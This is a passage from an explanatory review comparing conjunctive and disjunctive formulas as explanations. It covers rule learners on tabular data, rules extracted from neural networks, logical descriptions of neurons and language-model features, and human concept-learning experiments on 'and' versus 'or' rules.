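| Monks-1 | 83.3% | 91.2% / 80.5% | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| Car evaluation | 93.6% | 83.0% / 91.8% | 16.4 | 4.4 |
| Banknote | 99.0% | 90.0% / 88.5% | 27.2 | 2.6 |
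| Tic-tac-toe | 92.3% | 77.6% / 79.4% | 33.8 | 15.0 |

The DNFs are far shorter than the worst case. The k^k bound for k = 6 is 46,656 conjunctions, and the longest average length in the experiment was 15 conjunctions.

The comparison with trees is less clear. At k = 6, the better of the two DNFs beats the tree on five data sets, loses on five and ties on one, but choosing the better DNF means picking the class after seeing the test results. The DNF for the original class beats the tree on only two data sets.

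The sizes also need adjusting, because a tree has leaves for both classes, while a DNF describes one class and assigns everything else to the other. If half of the 51.4 leaves on Compas belong to each class, the tree has about 26 conjunctions for one class, still four times as many as the DNF. But most of those leaves contribute little. A Compas tree of depth 3 has 8 leaves and reaches 65.9%, only one point below the tree of depth 6. The large gap in size at k = 6 therefore reflects the lack of pruning in the trees as much as the properties of DNFs.

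On the banknote data, the DNF is short partly because the program finds fewer conjunctions than a larger k allows. With k = 2, it finds two conjunctions and reaches 89%, compared with 86% for the tree. With k = 6, it still finds only two or three and reaches 90%, compared with 99% for the tree.

Nearly all these figures are accuracies on a sample of real cases, so they don't show that a formula is exact. Compas, for example, contains 6,167 people, but its 25 two-valued features allow up to 33,554,432 combinations (fewer if some features exclude each other). The Monks data sets are an exception, because their test set contains all 432 possible inputs. On Monks-3, a single conjunction of at most two literals classifies 97.2% of them correctly, so disjunctions could add little accuracy. On Monks-1, the best average for any DNF was 91.2%.

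### A short formula that the program missed

The tic-tac-toe data set has a short exact DNF, although in the table it looks like the clearest case against DNFs. The task is to tell from a finished board whether x has won. Wang and colleagues point out that eight rules are enough, one for each row, column and diagonal, and their program found them. Each rule has three literals, for a total of 24.

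The exact rule is even a nested 6-DNF. Number the squares from 1 to 9, left to right and top to bottom, and let each number stand for "this square holds an x". The following grid then produces all eight lines:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 4 | |
| Row 2 | 2 | 8 | |
| Row 3 | 3 | 6 | |
| Row 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Row 5 | 7 | 8 | |
| Row 6 | 9 | | |

The left column of the board, for example, combines "1 and 4" from the first row with "7" from the fifth. The empty cells can hold any literals, since no conjunction uses them. So at k = 6 the language contained a perfect formula with eight conjunctions, but the program returned formulas with about fifteen that were right less than 80% of the time. The search caused this shortfall. Cooper and colleagues noticed that accuracy varied between runs and expect better search methods to help.

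### Limits on the number and length of rules

Wang and colleagues build the preference for short formulas into the learning itself. The user states roughly how many rules to expect and how long they should be. The program then searches for the set of rules that best balances this preference against fit to the data.

The rule sets, limited to three conditions per rule, were tested on ten data sets. On average, their accuracy ranked about level with random forests and support vector machines, neither of which produces readable rules, and ahead of two kinds of decision tree. The limit lowered accuracy on some problems. The rule sets reached 89% on chess positions, compared with 97% for one of the trees, and 76% on the game connect-4, compared with 86% for random forests.

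Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the limit on simulated data. They labelled random inputs with 20 hidden rules and had the program recover them. It used 12 rules on average and lost a little accuracy, and the loss grew with the number of features. They explain that a short rule carries less information about the class when there are many features. Tables with a few dozen columns are therefore a favourable test for short DNFs.

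In a study of coupons offered to drivers, one learned model was a single conjunction. It predicted that a person would use a coupon for a bar if they went to bars at least once a month, had no children in the car and did not work in farming, fishing or forestry. A linear model for the same coupons ranked drivers slightly better on average (0.795 against 0.776, where 1 is perfect), but it had about 93 nonzero weights, roughly twenty times the number of conditions in the rule sets.

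Wang and colleagues say that the number of conditions "loosely represents the cognitive load" of a model, but they didn't test this. They asked people whether they would use a coupon and didn't ask them to read the rules.

Later work on more data sets also finds rule sets of moderate size, with some loss of accuracy. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 79.2% with about forty rules on thirty tabular data sets. A deeper version of the method reached 83.2%, the best result among the tree and rule methods compared, but ensembles were still significantly more accurate.

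### Learned CNFs and learned DNFs

Most of this work is about learning DNFs. *Encouraging Experimental Results on Learning CNF* (Mooney, 1995) compared DNF with CNF using two programs that mirror each other. The DNF program adds conjunctions until they cover every positive example, and the CNF program adds disjunctions until they exclude every negative one. The five data sets concerned soybean diseases, votes in the US Congress, hearing disorders and two kinds of DNA sequence.

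The CNFs were never significantly less accurate than the DNFs, and on one of the DNA problems they were up to ten percentage points more accurate. They were also usually shorter. In one example from that DNA problem, the CNF had 17 literals and the DNF had 26.

The formulas for normal hearing show why. The CNF has 13 literals in ten clauses, of which eight are single literals and two are short disjunctions. The DNF has 34 literals, and all seven of its conjunctions repeat the condition "air = normal". Mooney calls concepts like this one "nearly conjunctive".

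This gives some support to researchers who prefer conjunctions, since most of the formula is a conjunction. It also shows how little an "or" can complicate a formula when it sits inside an "and". However, the two formulas fit the training examples in different ways and are not equivalent, so the comparison shows which form suited these problems, but not how long an exact translation from one to the other would be.

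### Formulas that imitate a network

The algorithm in *CFIRE* builds a DNF for each class of an existing classifier. It needs a sample of inputs and a local explainer, which is a program that scores how much each feature contributed to a decision. For each class, it proceeds in five steps:

1. Collect the inputs that the classifier puts in the class.
2. Run the local explainer on each of them and note the features that account for more than 1% of the total score.
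3. Find sets of features that are important together for at least 1% of these inputs, keeping only sets that cannot grow without losing some of the inputs they apply to.
4. For each set, draw the smallest box around the inputs it applies to, by giving each feature a range. If the box also contains many inputs from other classes, use a small decision tree to split it.
5. Choose boxes one at a time, always taking the one that covers the most inputs not yet covered.

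Each box is a conjunction of ranges, and the explanation is the disjunction of the chosen boxes. The experiments covered 14 data sets, with 4 to 57 features and up to nine classes, and 50 neural networks for each data set, 700 in all. The program ran with three local explainers and kept the result that agreed best with the network on the sample.

The formulas were short, averaging fewer than nine conjunctions per class on every data set. The average total across all classes ranged from 3.3 for a set of breast cancer records to 34.5 for a set of beans with seven classes. More features didn't necessarily mean more conjunctions, since the formulas for networks that detect spam from 57 features averaged 9.2 in total.

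Agreement with the network varied much more. The paper measures it on new inputs with the F1 score, which falls when rules give wrong answers or leave inputs uncovered. The average was 0.96 on one data set and at least 0.85 on eight of the 14, but only 0.55 for vehicle silhouettes and 0.41 for an artificial data set, even with about 19 and 25 conjunctions. Gaps in coverage explain part of the shortfall. On a set of wines, the rules were right 85% of the time when they applied, but the F1 score was 0.66. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) finds that rule learners often cover too few inputs, and reports that its own method raises coverage more than 2.5-fold over the next best.

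A longer formula can agree slightly better with the classifier. *CFIRE* also tests Anchors, an older method that finds a conjunction for each individual decision, and lets it join as many of these as it needs. On a set of credit records, Anchors reached an F1 score of 0.89 with 68 conjunctions, while the CFIRE algorithm reached 0.86 with 14. The gain of 0.03 took almost five times as many conjunctions, and even 68 didn't describe the classifier exactly.

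The paper counts conjunctions but not the literals in them, and the third step favours large sets of features, so some conjunctions may be long. But the printed examples are short. The explanation for one network that predicts whether people will donate blood has one rule for each class, with three ranges in total.

The same network also shows that two approximate formulas can score equally well and still give a donor different explanations, whereas two exact formulas for a classifier must agree on every input. With one local explainer, the rule for donors uses how recently they last gave blood and how much they have given in total. With another, it uses only the total amount, and how recently they gave appears in the rule for non-donors instead. The two explanations have nearly the same F1 score (0.90).

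### When one unit needs several rules

Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, use networks designed to resemble a DNF, in which one layer of units behaves roughly like conjunctions and the next roughly like disjunctions. After training, a program rounds each weight to one of three values, meaning "required present", "required absent" or "ignored", and reads off a logical formula.

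Rounding lowered the F1 score by 0.32 on a data set of mushrooms and by 0.12 on one of cars. Baugh and colleagues trace part of the loss to units that no single conjunction can describe. In their example, a unit has five inputs with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. It switches on when the first and fifth features are absent and at least two of the conditions "not a2", "not a3" and "a4" hold. After rounding, all three must hold. Describing the original unit exactly takes three conjunctions, one for each pair of these conditions.

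The unit therefore counts, as the majority function does, and its DNF can grow in the same way. Suppose a unit has one weight of 6 and ten of 0.55. Under the formula these networks use, it switches on when the main condition and at least five of the ten minor ones hold. An exact DNF for this needs 252 conjunctions, while a threshold condition expresses it in one line.

Baugh and colleagues split each such unit into all the conjunctions it needs, which reduced the loss to 0.03 or less on nine of ten data sets. On the tenth, on forest cover, splitting did slightly worse than rounding (0.043 against 0.036). The time to split a unit grows exponentially with the number of inputs it uses.

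The resulting formulas were still short in most cases. For a large set of diabetes records, the formula had about 28 rules with two literals each on average and an F1 score of 0.86. A decision tree without a depth limit scored 0.87 and had 31,394 branches. For the forest data, the count of 39 rules is misleading because a reader cannot directly interpret their literals, which are the outputs of another neural network. Those rules also scored well below an ordinary decision tree (0.82 against 0.91).

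### Adding rules up instead of joining them with "or"

A DNF treats its conjunctions equally, since any one of them is enough to make it true. In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) find that much of a rule learner's accuracy comes from weighting its rules differently. They generated rules at random and learned only how many points each should add to or subtract from a class's score. This was more accurate than every published gradient-trained rule learner they tested.

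Their own system, FLARE, adds up points assigned to conjunctions. Each conjunction has at most three conditions, and most have only one. On 42 data sets, FLARE beat the other rule learners by 7.7 to 12.4 points of F1 (out of 100). It was about as accurate as random forests and roughly one point behind the best tree ensembles. It also runs on tables with as many as 1,776 features, far more than the other experiments here used.

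The rules stay short, but the explanation is no longer a DNF. Conditions can hold partially. For example, a 27-year-old is "young" to degree 0.92. To see why FLARE predicts a low income for one person in a census, a reader has to add up several positive and negative contributions. Another 28 rules apply only slightly. Majority is a special case of such a sum, so writing the classifier with only "and" and "or" could again take exponentially many conjunctions.

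## Measurements inside neural networks: describing neurons with "and", "or" and "not"

A neural network is made of many small units called neurons. Each neuron turns every input into a number, its activation. Once we choose a cut-off for that number, the neuron is a classifier, active on some inputs and inactive on the rest. Researchers can then look for a formula that describes when it is active, where the literals are concepts that people have names for. Nobody designed these classifiers to be readable, and the formulas that fit them best contain a lot of "or".

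### Searching for the best overlap

Mu and Andreas (2020) introduced this method in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. They applied it to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes in images. Each neuron has a separate activation for each part of an image. The vocabulary came from another set of images, whose pixels carry labels for 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, colours and kinds of scene.

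The search has three steps:

1. Mark the pixels on which the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5%. The neuron counts as active there and nowhere else.
2. Score every concept by intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of pixels where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of the two is true.
3. Keep the ten concepts with the highest scores, extend each with every other concept using "and", "or" or "and not", and keep the ten best of the resulting formulas. Repeat this up to a maximum length. Computer scientists call this a beam search.

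If a neuron is active on 100 pixels and a formula holds on 150, with 50 in common, the IoU is 50/200, or 0.25. An exact description would have an IoU of 1.

The average IoU rose from 0.059 with a single concept to 0.099 with up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. For one neuron, the best single concept is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula joins eight kinds of sports venue with "or", excludes football fields and railings, and reaches an IoU of 0.17.

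These formulas are far from exact. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) measured formulas of three concepts in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. On average, the neuron was active on only 18% of the pixels where its formula held, so the formula was not a sufficient condition for the neuron to be active. It was not a necessary condition either, because it held on only 15% of the pixels where the neuron was active.

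It is also easy to raise the score by adding an "or". Suppose a formula has an IoU of 0.1. Adding a concept with "or" brings in new pixels, and the IoU rises if the number of new pixels where the neuron is active is more than a tenth of the number where it is inactive. The longer formula therefore scores higher even if the neuron is inactive on 90% of the new pixels.

Raising the maximum formula length cannot lower the best possible score, because shorter formulas remain available. La Rosa and colleagues point out that longer formulas can increase IoU artificially. The rise from 0.059 to 0.099 is therefore weak evidence that the extra concepts describe what a neuron does, especially since Mu and Andreas used the same images to choose the formulas and to score them.

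### Unrelated concepts in one formula

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand, along with their ten-concept formulas.

| What the formula contains | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Concepts with related names, such as things found in bathrooms | 50 |
| Concepts with unrelated names but a common visual pattern | 28 |
| A concept with an exception, such as "(water or river) and not blue" | 10 |
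| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 |

They call the last 40 neurons (31%) polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the same explanation, but says only that the concepts "appear unrelated from a human perspective".

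That qualification matters for the 28 neurons in the second row. One of them has the formula "cradle or bus or fire escape". Mu and Andreas concluded that it detects vertical rails, which the vocabulary has no word for. Someone who overlooked the rails would have counted the neuron as polysemantic. Of the 128 formulas, 68 combine concepts whose names seem unrelated, and the inspectors separated the 28 from the other 40 by judgement alone.

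A long "or" can therefore arise in at least three ways. The neuron may have several roles, the vocabulary may lack a word for its single role, or the search may have picked up chance overlaps.

### Separate formulas for weak and strong activations

Looking only at the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations leaves out most of what it does. La Rosa and colleagues instead use a clustering algorithm to sort all of a neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges, then search for a separate formula of up to three concepts for each range. One neuron's formulas all concern streets, and the settings become more specific as the activation rises. Another neuron's formulas concern windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

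When they inspected 128 neurons by hand, about 85% had unrelated concepts somewhere across the five ranges. They warn that this judgement is subjective. The figure is also hard to compare with the earlier 31%, because a neuron now counts as having one role only if all the concepts in its five formulas, up to fifteen in total, are related.

### Testing for chance overlaps

La Rosa and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks, which have not learned any concepts. The search still returned formulas, typically colours or very common things joined by "or", such as "black or blue or grey". In the trained ResNet-18, formulas of this kind made up 93% of those for the weakest activation range, 37% for the next range, and at most 1% for each of the three stronger ranges. The formulas for strong activations are therefore not just noise, although individual concepts in them could be.

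The IoU alone would not have revealed the problem. It averaged 0.27 in the weakest range, where the formulas are mostly uninformative, and 0.09 in the strongest. A formula that holds everywhere has an IoU equal to the share of pixels on which the neuron is active, so this uninformative formula scores high for a neuron that is often active.

Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and one of its neurons probably has this problem. The neuron's formula has an IoU of 0.586 but requires only that the first sentence contain a noun and that the second not contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Most pairs of sentences presumably meet these conditions. Mu and Andreas list the neuron's role as unclear.

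*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) warns that small positive IoU scores may be due to chance. It instead tests whether a neuron's activations differ significantly between inputs with and without a concept. At the usual 5% significance level, about 55 of 1,105 unrelated concepts would still pass, so a search over many formulas needs a stricter level or a check on fresh data.

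Random controls in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) show how much picking the best of several descriptions can raise a score. PRISM groups the passages that strongly activate a neuron in a language model, and a second language model describes each group. Each neuron gets five descriptions, in effect joined by "or". A description's score is how often text written to fit it activates the neuron more than ordinary text does, where 0.5 is chance.

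| Descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Written for groups of random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Borrowed from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Borrowed descriptions score close to chance on average, but the best of five reaches 0.65. The neuron's own descriptions beat both controls in both columns, so they capture some of its behaviour, but their average of 0.65 suggests that some of the five fit poorly. Because PRISM always produces five descriptions, their number is not evidence that a neuron has several roles, so the paper measures how similar the five are instead. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also groups a neuron's activations by meaning, and reports that the resulting explanations track its activations better than those from a single pass.

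The beam search is another source of error, because it cannot undo earlier choices. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU for a given maximum length. With up to three concepts, the beam search returned a different formula for 9% of the neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. The optimal formulas had only slightly higher IoU (0.077 instead of 0.073 for the affected neurons in ResNet-18), but in most cases they contained different concepts.

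Even the order of the connectives can be arbitrary. For one neuron, the beam search returned "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", and the exact search returned "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit". The two formulas have the same IoU because no image in the data shows a ball pit in a dining room. Only the second predicts that the neuron would respond to such an image.

### Adding a missing word

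We can test whether the vocabulary is at fault by extending it and searching again. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) does this with an image model that labels pixels with any words the user supplies. The best description of one neuron had been "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093, although the neuron seemed to respond to shops and shop windows. After the researchers added the missing words, the formula included new concepts and its IoU rose. This is a fair test, since the search ignores a new word that doesn't improve the overlap. But the researchers report it for selected neurons, so we can't infer how many neurons seem polysemantic only because the vocabulary lacks the right word.

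The concepts in a formula also depend on whether a person or a model labels the images. When La Rosa and Gilpin replaced human labels with the model's, using the same list of concepts, only 56% of the concepts in the formulas for the strongest activations stayed the same, though some changes were trivial, such as "CD player" becoming "video player". A concept in an "or" may therefore reflect the labels more than the neuron.

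An unsuitable vocabulary can even produce a high score. La Rosa and Gilpin took a network trained to identify bird species and looked for formulas using labelled images of everyday scenes. One of the best-fitting concepts was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. In a study, 100 people rated how many of a formula's concepts were relevant to the network's task, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Formulas from the everyday images averaged 1.51, compared with 4.30 for formulas from bird images with a vocabulary chosen for birds.

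Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a neuron is polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary, because the set of inputs that activate it is itself a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. They cite Cammarata (2026), who argues that neurons that seem polysemantic often detect one coherent pattern.

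### Changing the input

Overlap shows only that a neuron is active where a concept appears, so a stronger test is to add the concept to an image and see what changes. One neuron in Mu and Andreas's image network contributes to the prediction "clean room" and, according to its formula, also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The odd item in the "or" therefore affects the prediction, which supports the view that the neuron has several roles.

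The same picture did not fool the other networks they tried, so this combination seems to be a quirk of one network. But they chose such examples by hand and didn't test every concept in every formula this way. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that they did not validate whether their explanations are grounded in the model's behaviour.

### Rules for features of language models

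Much recent work describes "features" instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity at one point in a model as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item is a feature, and researchers hope it has only one role.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) write formulas for features in GPT-2 small, an early language model, in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They study the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one. A typical rule is that a feature is active if the current word is "then" and "if" came earlier. Each rule is a conjunction of two conditions, and a feature's description joins its rules with "or", so the description is a 2-DNF.

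One rule explains most of the behaviour of the "if ... then" feature, but most features need around 100 rules for a good description. Features in later layers need more rules, and the rules fit them less well. These rule lists are much longer than most formulas learned from tables of data.

A list with so many rules might only record which words happened to occur in the training passages. Friedman and colleagues therefore tested the rules on separate passages, and the rules still predicted the features fairly well, especially in early layers. However, the test was easy in one respect, because it compared the passages that activate a feature most strongly with passages that don't activate it at all.

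Describing many features also requires "and not". One feature is active at the end of web addresses, but much less so if "twitter" has appeared. The paper's abstract reports such exceptions for over a quarter of the features in the first layer. Friedman and colleagues tested whether the exceptions were real by inserting the suppressing word into passages that satisfied the rule, and the activation fell further with each copy. These exceptions are easy to miss if one looks only at the passages with the strongest activations. A few features depend instead on how often a word occurs, and a threshold condition would describe them better than a list of rules.

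*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) has a language model describe features in a small formal language. A description can refer to exact words, variants of a word, categories such as "colour" and the surrounding context, and can combine these in sequence or with "or". In automated tests, the descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary English ones. They were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 55 and 139 for two existing methods. Descriptions of features in later layers needed more components.

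The "or" in this language can describe a feature with two roles, such as one that responds to clothing and to the name Ernest. Describing a feature with many roles often produces a long, incoherent list, and Boggust and colleagues say their language doesn't solve polysemanticity.

Combining features or neurons with "and" can sometimes remove an "or". In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one neuron is active for both tigers and cars, but other neurons are also active for tigers. Requiring all of them to be active at once can pick out the tigers, even though no single neuron does. However, in the type of autoencoder they analyse, each neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary, so an "and" of neurons describes a convex region, one that contains every point between any two of its points. Such an "and" cannot exactly describe a concept that consists of two separate groups of inputs with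 something else between them, so an "or" is needed.

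## Experiments on learning concepts from examples

In most experiments that compare "and" with "or", people have to discover a rule rather than read one. The experimenter chooses a rule, shows examples that satisfy it and examples that don't, and measures how long people take to work it out. Psychologists call "a and b" a conjunctive concept and "a or b" a disjunctive one.

### The card task

Bruner, Goodnow and Austin introduced the standard task in their 1956 book *A Study of Thinking*. A participant sees an array of cards (81 in the original version) that differ in attributes such as the colour and shape of their figures. The experimenter chooses a rule, such as "red and square", and points out one card that satisfies it. The participant then picks other cards, learns after each pick whether the card satisfies the rule, and tries to identify the rule in as few picks as possible.

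McGlynn (1967), in *Selection Strategies in Cooperative Group Concept Attainment*, distinguishes two basic strategies for this task. In scanning, a person tests particular guesses about the rule. In focusing, the person starts from a card that satisfies the rule and changes one attribute at a time, so each pick shows whether that attribute matters. Suppose the starting card shows a large red square and the rule is "red and square". A large blue square fails, so colour matters, and a large red circle fails, so shape matters too. A small red square passes, so size doesn't matter.

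If the rule is "red or square", the same picks are misleading. The blue square passes because it is still a square, and the red circle because it is still red. The small red square passes too, so it looks as if no attribute matters. Looking for what the passing cards have in common doesn't help either, since a red circle and a blue square share neither colour nor shape. Bruner and colleagues found that adults kept looking for common features anyway. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Thinking in Children* (Snow, 1967) describes their "common element fallacy", in which people propose whatever the passing cards share.

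Focusing works for "or" rules if the participant starts from a card that fails. If the rule is "red or square", changing a large blue circle to red makes it pass, and so does changing it to a square, but changing its size does not. However, the experimenter has shown the participant a passing card, so the participant has to find a failing one first.

A failing card is also less informative when attributes have more than two values. The original cards had four attributes with three values each. Four picks are enough to identify an "and" by focusing, because the starting card already shows the right values. A failing card shows only wrong ones, so an "or" can take about twice as many picks. Part of the difficulty of "or" therefore came from the task and would have slowed a computer too. But "or" was still harder when Conant and Trabasso (1964) gave participants equal information about both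 kinds of rule, so the task doesn't explain all of the difficulty.

Snow gave a version of the task to 97 children aged five to thirteen, who sorted cards by a hidden rule. For "red and square", eight red squares followed the rule, and eight cards that were either red circles or blue squares didn't. For "red or square", four red circles and four blue squares followed the rule, and eight blue circles didn't. The two problems have the same structure with the labels swapped, but the children made more errors on "or" at every age. However, Snow began each problem by revealing a card that followed the rule. In the first problem that card was both red and square, while in the second it had only one of those features.

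### The order of difficulty

To discover a rule, people have to find out which features matter and how they combine. Later experimenters often told participants one of these and left them to discover the other.

In *Learning conceptual rules*, Salatas and Bourne (1974) told 96 students which two features mattered, such as "yellow" and "three figures", and had them discover the rule connecting them. The students classified slides one at a time, and a light showed the right answer after each response. A quarter of the slides had both features, a quarter had neither, and half had exactly one. Each student worked on one of eight rules until they gave twelve correct answers in a row. The table shows the average number of trials to solution for six of the rules.

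| Features negated | Rule with "and" | Trials | Rule with "or" | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | a and b | 6.92 | a or b | 8.83 |
| One | a and not b | 32.50 | not a or b | 60.58 |
| Both | not a and not b | 49.17 | not a or not b | 35.00 |

The other two rules were "exactly one of a and b" (40.33 trials) and "both or neither" (66.42).

The difference between "a and b" and "a or b" was only two trials, and with twelve students per rule it was not statistically reliable. Negation made a much larger difference. The conjunction "a and not b" took almost four times as many trials as the disjunction "a or b". When both features were negated, the rule with "or" was easier, and that difference was reliable.

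This matters for explanations because researchers usually allow conjunctions to include negated features. The abductive explanation of a refused loan, "not b and not c", has the same form as the rule that took 49 trials.

How much harder negation makes a rule probably depends on whether the absence of a feature has its own name. The slides came in three colours, so "not yellow" could mean red or blue. McGlynn used attributes with only two values, so "not red" always meant the one other colour. Pairs of students in that experiment found "not a and not b" the second easiest of five rules, after "a and b". In the loan example, "not b" likewise has a natural name, "has arrears".

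According to Salatas and Bourne, at least a dozen earlier comparisons had found the same order of difficulty for four of these rules. "A and b" was the easiest, followed by "a or b", "if a then b" (equivalent to "not a or b") and "both or neither". The order of the first two is not always the same. *Bidimensional Rule Difficulty and Problem Solving Strategy* (Raney, 1981) studied 48 people learning the first three rules. "And" was easiest for participants who knew the connective and had to find the features, but "or" was easiest for those who knew the features and had to find the connective. In both groups, only "if a then b" differed clearly in difficulty from the other two. Salatas and Bourne add that people with enough practice find all the rules equally easy.

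### Why "and" might be easier

One explanation is habit. Snow summarises Bruner's everyday evidence that people are used to conjunctions: a phrase such as "green apples" already describes one, whereas disjunctive categories need clumsier labels. Salatas and Bourne extend an unpublished model by Sawyer and Johnson in which learners begin by sorting as if the rule were "a and b". A rule's difficulty score rises with each kind of slide that it puts in a different class from the one learners expect. The score doubles if the rule puts slides with both features in the same class as slides with neither. Salatas and Bourne call these weights arbitrary, but the weights correctly predicted the order of difficulty of all eight rules except for two pairs of neighbours. Students also made about five times as many errors on slides with both features when the rule put those slides in the negative class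 as when it put them in the positive class.

Other evidence fits the habit account less well. Raney cites two 1976 studies of how people sort before they have learned anything. Depending on the study and the features, only 12% to 29% of participants began as if the rule were "and". Snow reasoned that a gap due to experience should widen as children grow older, but the gap stayed nearly constant between ages seven and thirteen. It was narrower among the five-year-olds, as the habit account predicts, though Snow attributed this to chance.

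Neisser and Weene (1962) instead sorted rules into three levels by their structure. Level I contains single features and their negations. Level II contains rules that join two features with one "and" or one "or". Level III contains "exactly one" and "both or neither", which need both connectives. In their experiment, the two level III rules were reliably harder than three level II conjunctions. But "a and b" and "a or b" are both at level II, so the levels can't explain why one would be harder than the other.

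In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) measured a concept's complexity by the number of literals in its shortest formula. He tested all 41 types of concept that have three or four features and two to four positive examples. Participants studied imaginary amoebas for a fixed time, with the members of a species in the top half of the screen and the non-members below, and then classified each amoeba from memory. Among concepts with the same number of features and positive examples, accuracy fell as the shortest formula got longer.

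Formula length is 2 for both "a and b" and "a or b", so it can't explain why "or" is harder to learn. Feldman attributes the difference to which group is labelled positive. Both rules split the four combinations of two features into groups of one and three, but "a and b" holds for the group of one and "a or b" for the group of three. People did better when the smaller group was the positive class. Formula length and this labelling effect together explained about half of the variation in accuracy. If the labelling effect is the whole reason "or" is harder, the remedy is to describe the smaller class rather than avoid "or". For example, a bank that refuses only applicants with neither of two assets could state the rule for refusals.

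Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (2013), raise several objections to Feldman's account. Some of his formulas were not the shortest possible. For example, he gives six literals for a concept that four can express:

(not a and not c) or (not b and c).

With the correct formulas, the predictions are much less successful. The scores also depend on which connectives are allowed. With a connective for "exactly one", that rule needs two literals instead of four, and allowing this connective also weakens the predictions. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird see no good reason to exclude it.

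Their own theory is that people remember a concept as a set of possibilities, called mental models, and merge possibilities that differ only in an irrelevant feature. The concept "a and b" is a single possibility. The concept "a or b" starts as three possibilities, which merge into two, one where a is present and one where a is absent and b is present. The theory therefore predicts that "or" is harder to learn. The number of models explains 57% of the variation in Feldman's data, compared with about 50% for a later theory of Feldman's and 42% for a theory by Vigo based on how similar a concept's members are to one another.

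The next table applies all four accounts to the eight rules in Salatas and Bourne's experiment, treating each feature as either present or absent when counting literals and models.

| Rule, from easiest to hardest | Habit score | Level | Literals | Mental models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0 | II | 2 | 1 |
| a or b | 4 | II | 2 | 2 |
| a and not b | 6 | II | 2 | 1 |
| not a or not b | 5 | II | 2 | 2 |
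| exactly one of a and b | 10 | III | 4 | 2 |
| not a and not b | 9 | II | 2 | 1 |
| not a or b | 12 | II | 2 | 2 |
| both or neither | 16 | III | 4 | 2 |

Only the habit score comes close to the observed order. The other three accounts treat the presence and absence of a feature alike, so they predict that "not a and not b" is no harder than "a and b", though it took seven times as many trials. Feldman's labelling effect doesn't explain the difference, because the positive class of "not a and not b" is also the smaller one. The experiments may conflict because Salatas and Bourne named two features in advance, which presumably led students to expect those features in positive examples, while Feldman assigned the values at random and named none of them.

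Goodwin and Johnson-Laird also report how people describe concepts in their own words. Participants learned which positions of three switches turned on a light and then stated the rule. Only 2% of the descriptions were the shortest possible formulas. Most were disjunctions, so people readily used "or" to express rules they had found themselves. Many descriptions went beyond "and", "or" and "not". One participant wrote that the light comes on when the switches are "all on or all off", and another used the number of switches turned to the right, which is a threshold condition.

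### Categories made of two separate groups

The members of a disjunctive category may have no feature in common. In *Similarity-Dissimilarity Competition in Disjunctive Classification Tasks*, Mathy, Haladjian and colleagues (2013) tested whether it matters how different the subgroups of such a category are. Each of 54 students learned one category of shapes, such as "(simple and dark) or (complex and light)", in which size was irrelevant.

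Making the dark shapes darker relative to the light ones moves the two subgroups further apart, which should make them harder to see as one category. It also moves both subgroups away from the shapes outside the category, which should make them easier to distinguish from those shapes. The second effect seemed to outweigh the first, but only after the students had learned the category. Their typical response time then fell from about 1.6 to 1.4 seconds as the distance between the subgroups grew. The distance had no reliable effect on errors during learning or on how long learning took.

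Variation within a subgroup had the opposite effect. When the irrelevant feature varied more, errors after learning rose from 0.2% to 2.0%. Mathy and colleagues suggest that people store such a category as separate clusters, which are easiest to use when each is compact and far from the others. Each conjunction in a DNF would then correspond to one cluster. The evidence is limited because each of the nine combinations of distances had only six students, and the experiment included no conjunctive category for comparison.

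### When people know something about the features

Coloured shapes give people no reason to expect one rule over another. Pazzani (1990), in *The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Concept Acquisition*, instead used photographs of people with balloons. The balloon was small or large and yellow or purple, and an adult or a child was either stretching it or dipping it in water. Some students predicted whether each example was an "alpha", a meaningless label. Others saw the same examples but predicted whether the person would manage to inflate the balloon. The two tasks differed only in one line of the instructions and in the feedback.

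The table shows the average trial on which students made their last error. The first two rules come from an experiment with 88 students, and the third from a later one with 54.

| Rule | "Alpha" task | Inflation task |
|---|---|---|
| small and yellow | 18.0 | 29.1 |
| adult or stretched | 30.8 | 9.4 |
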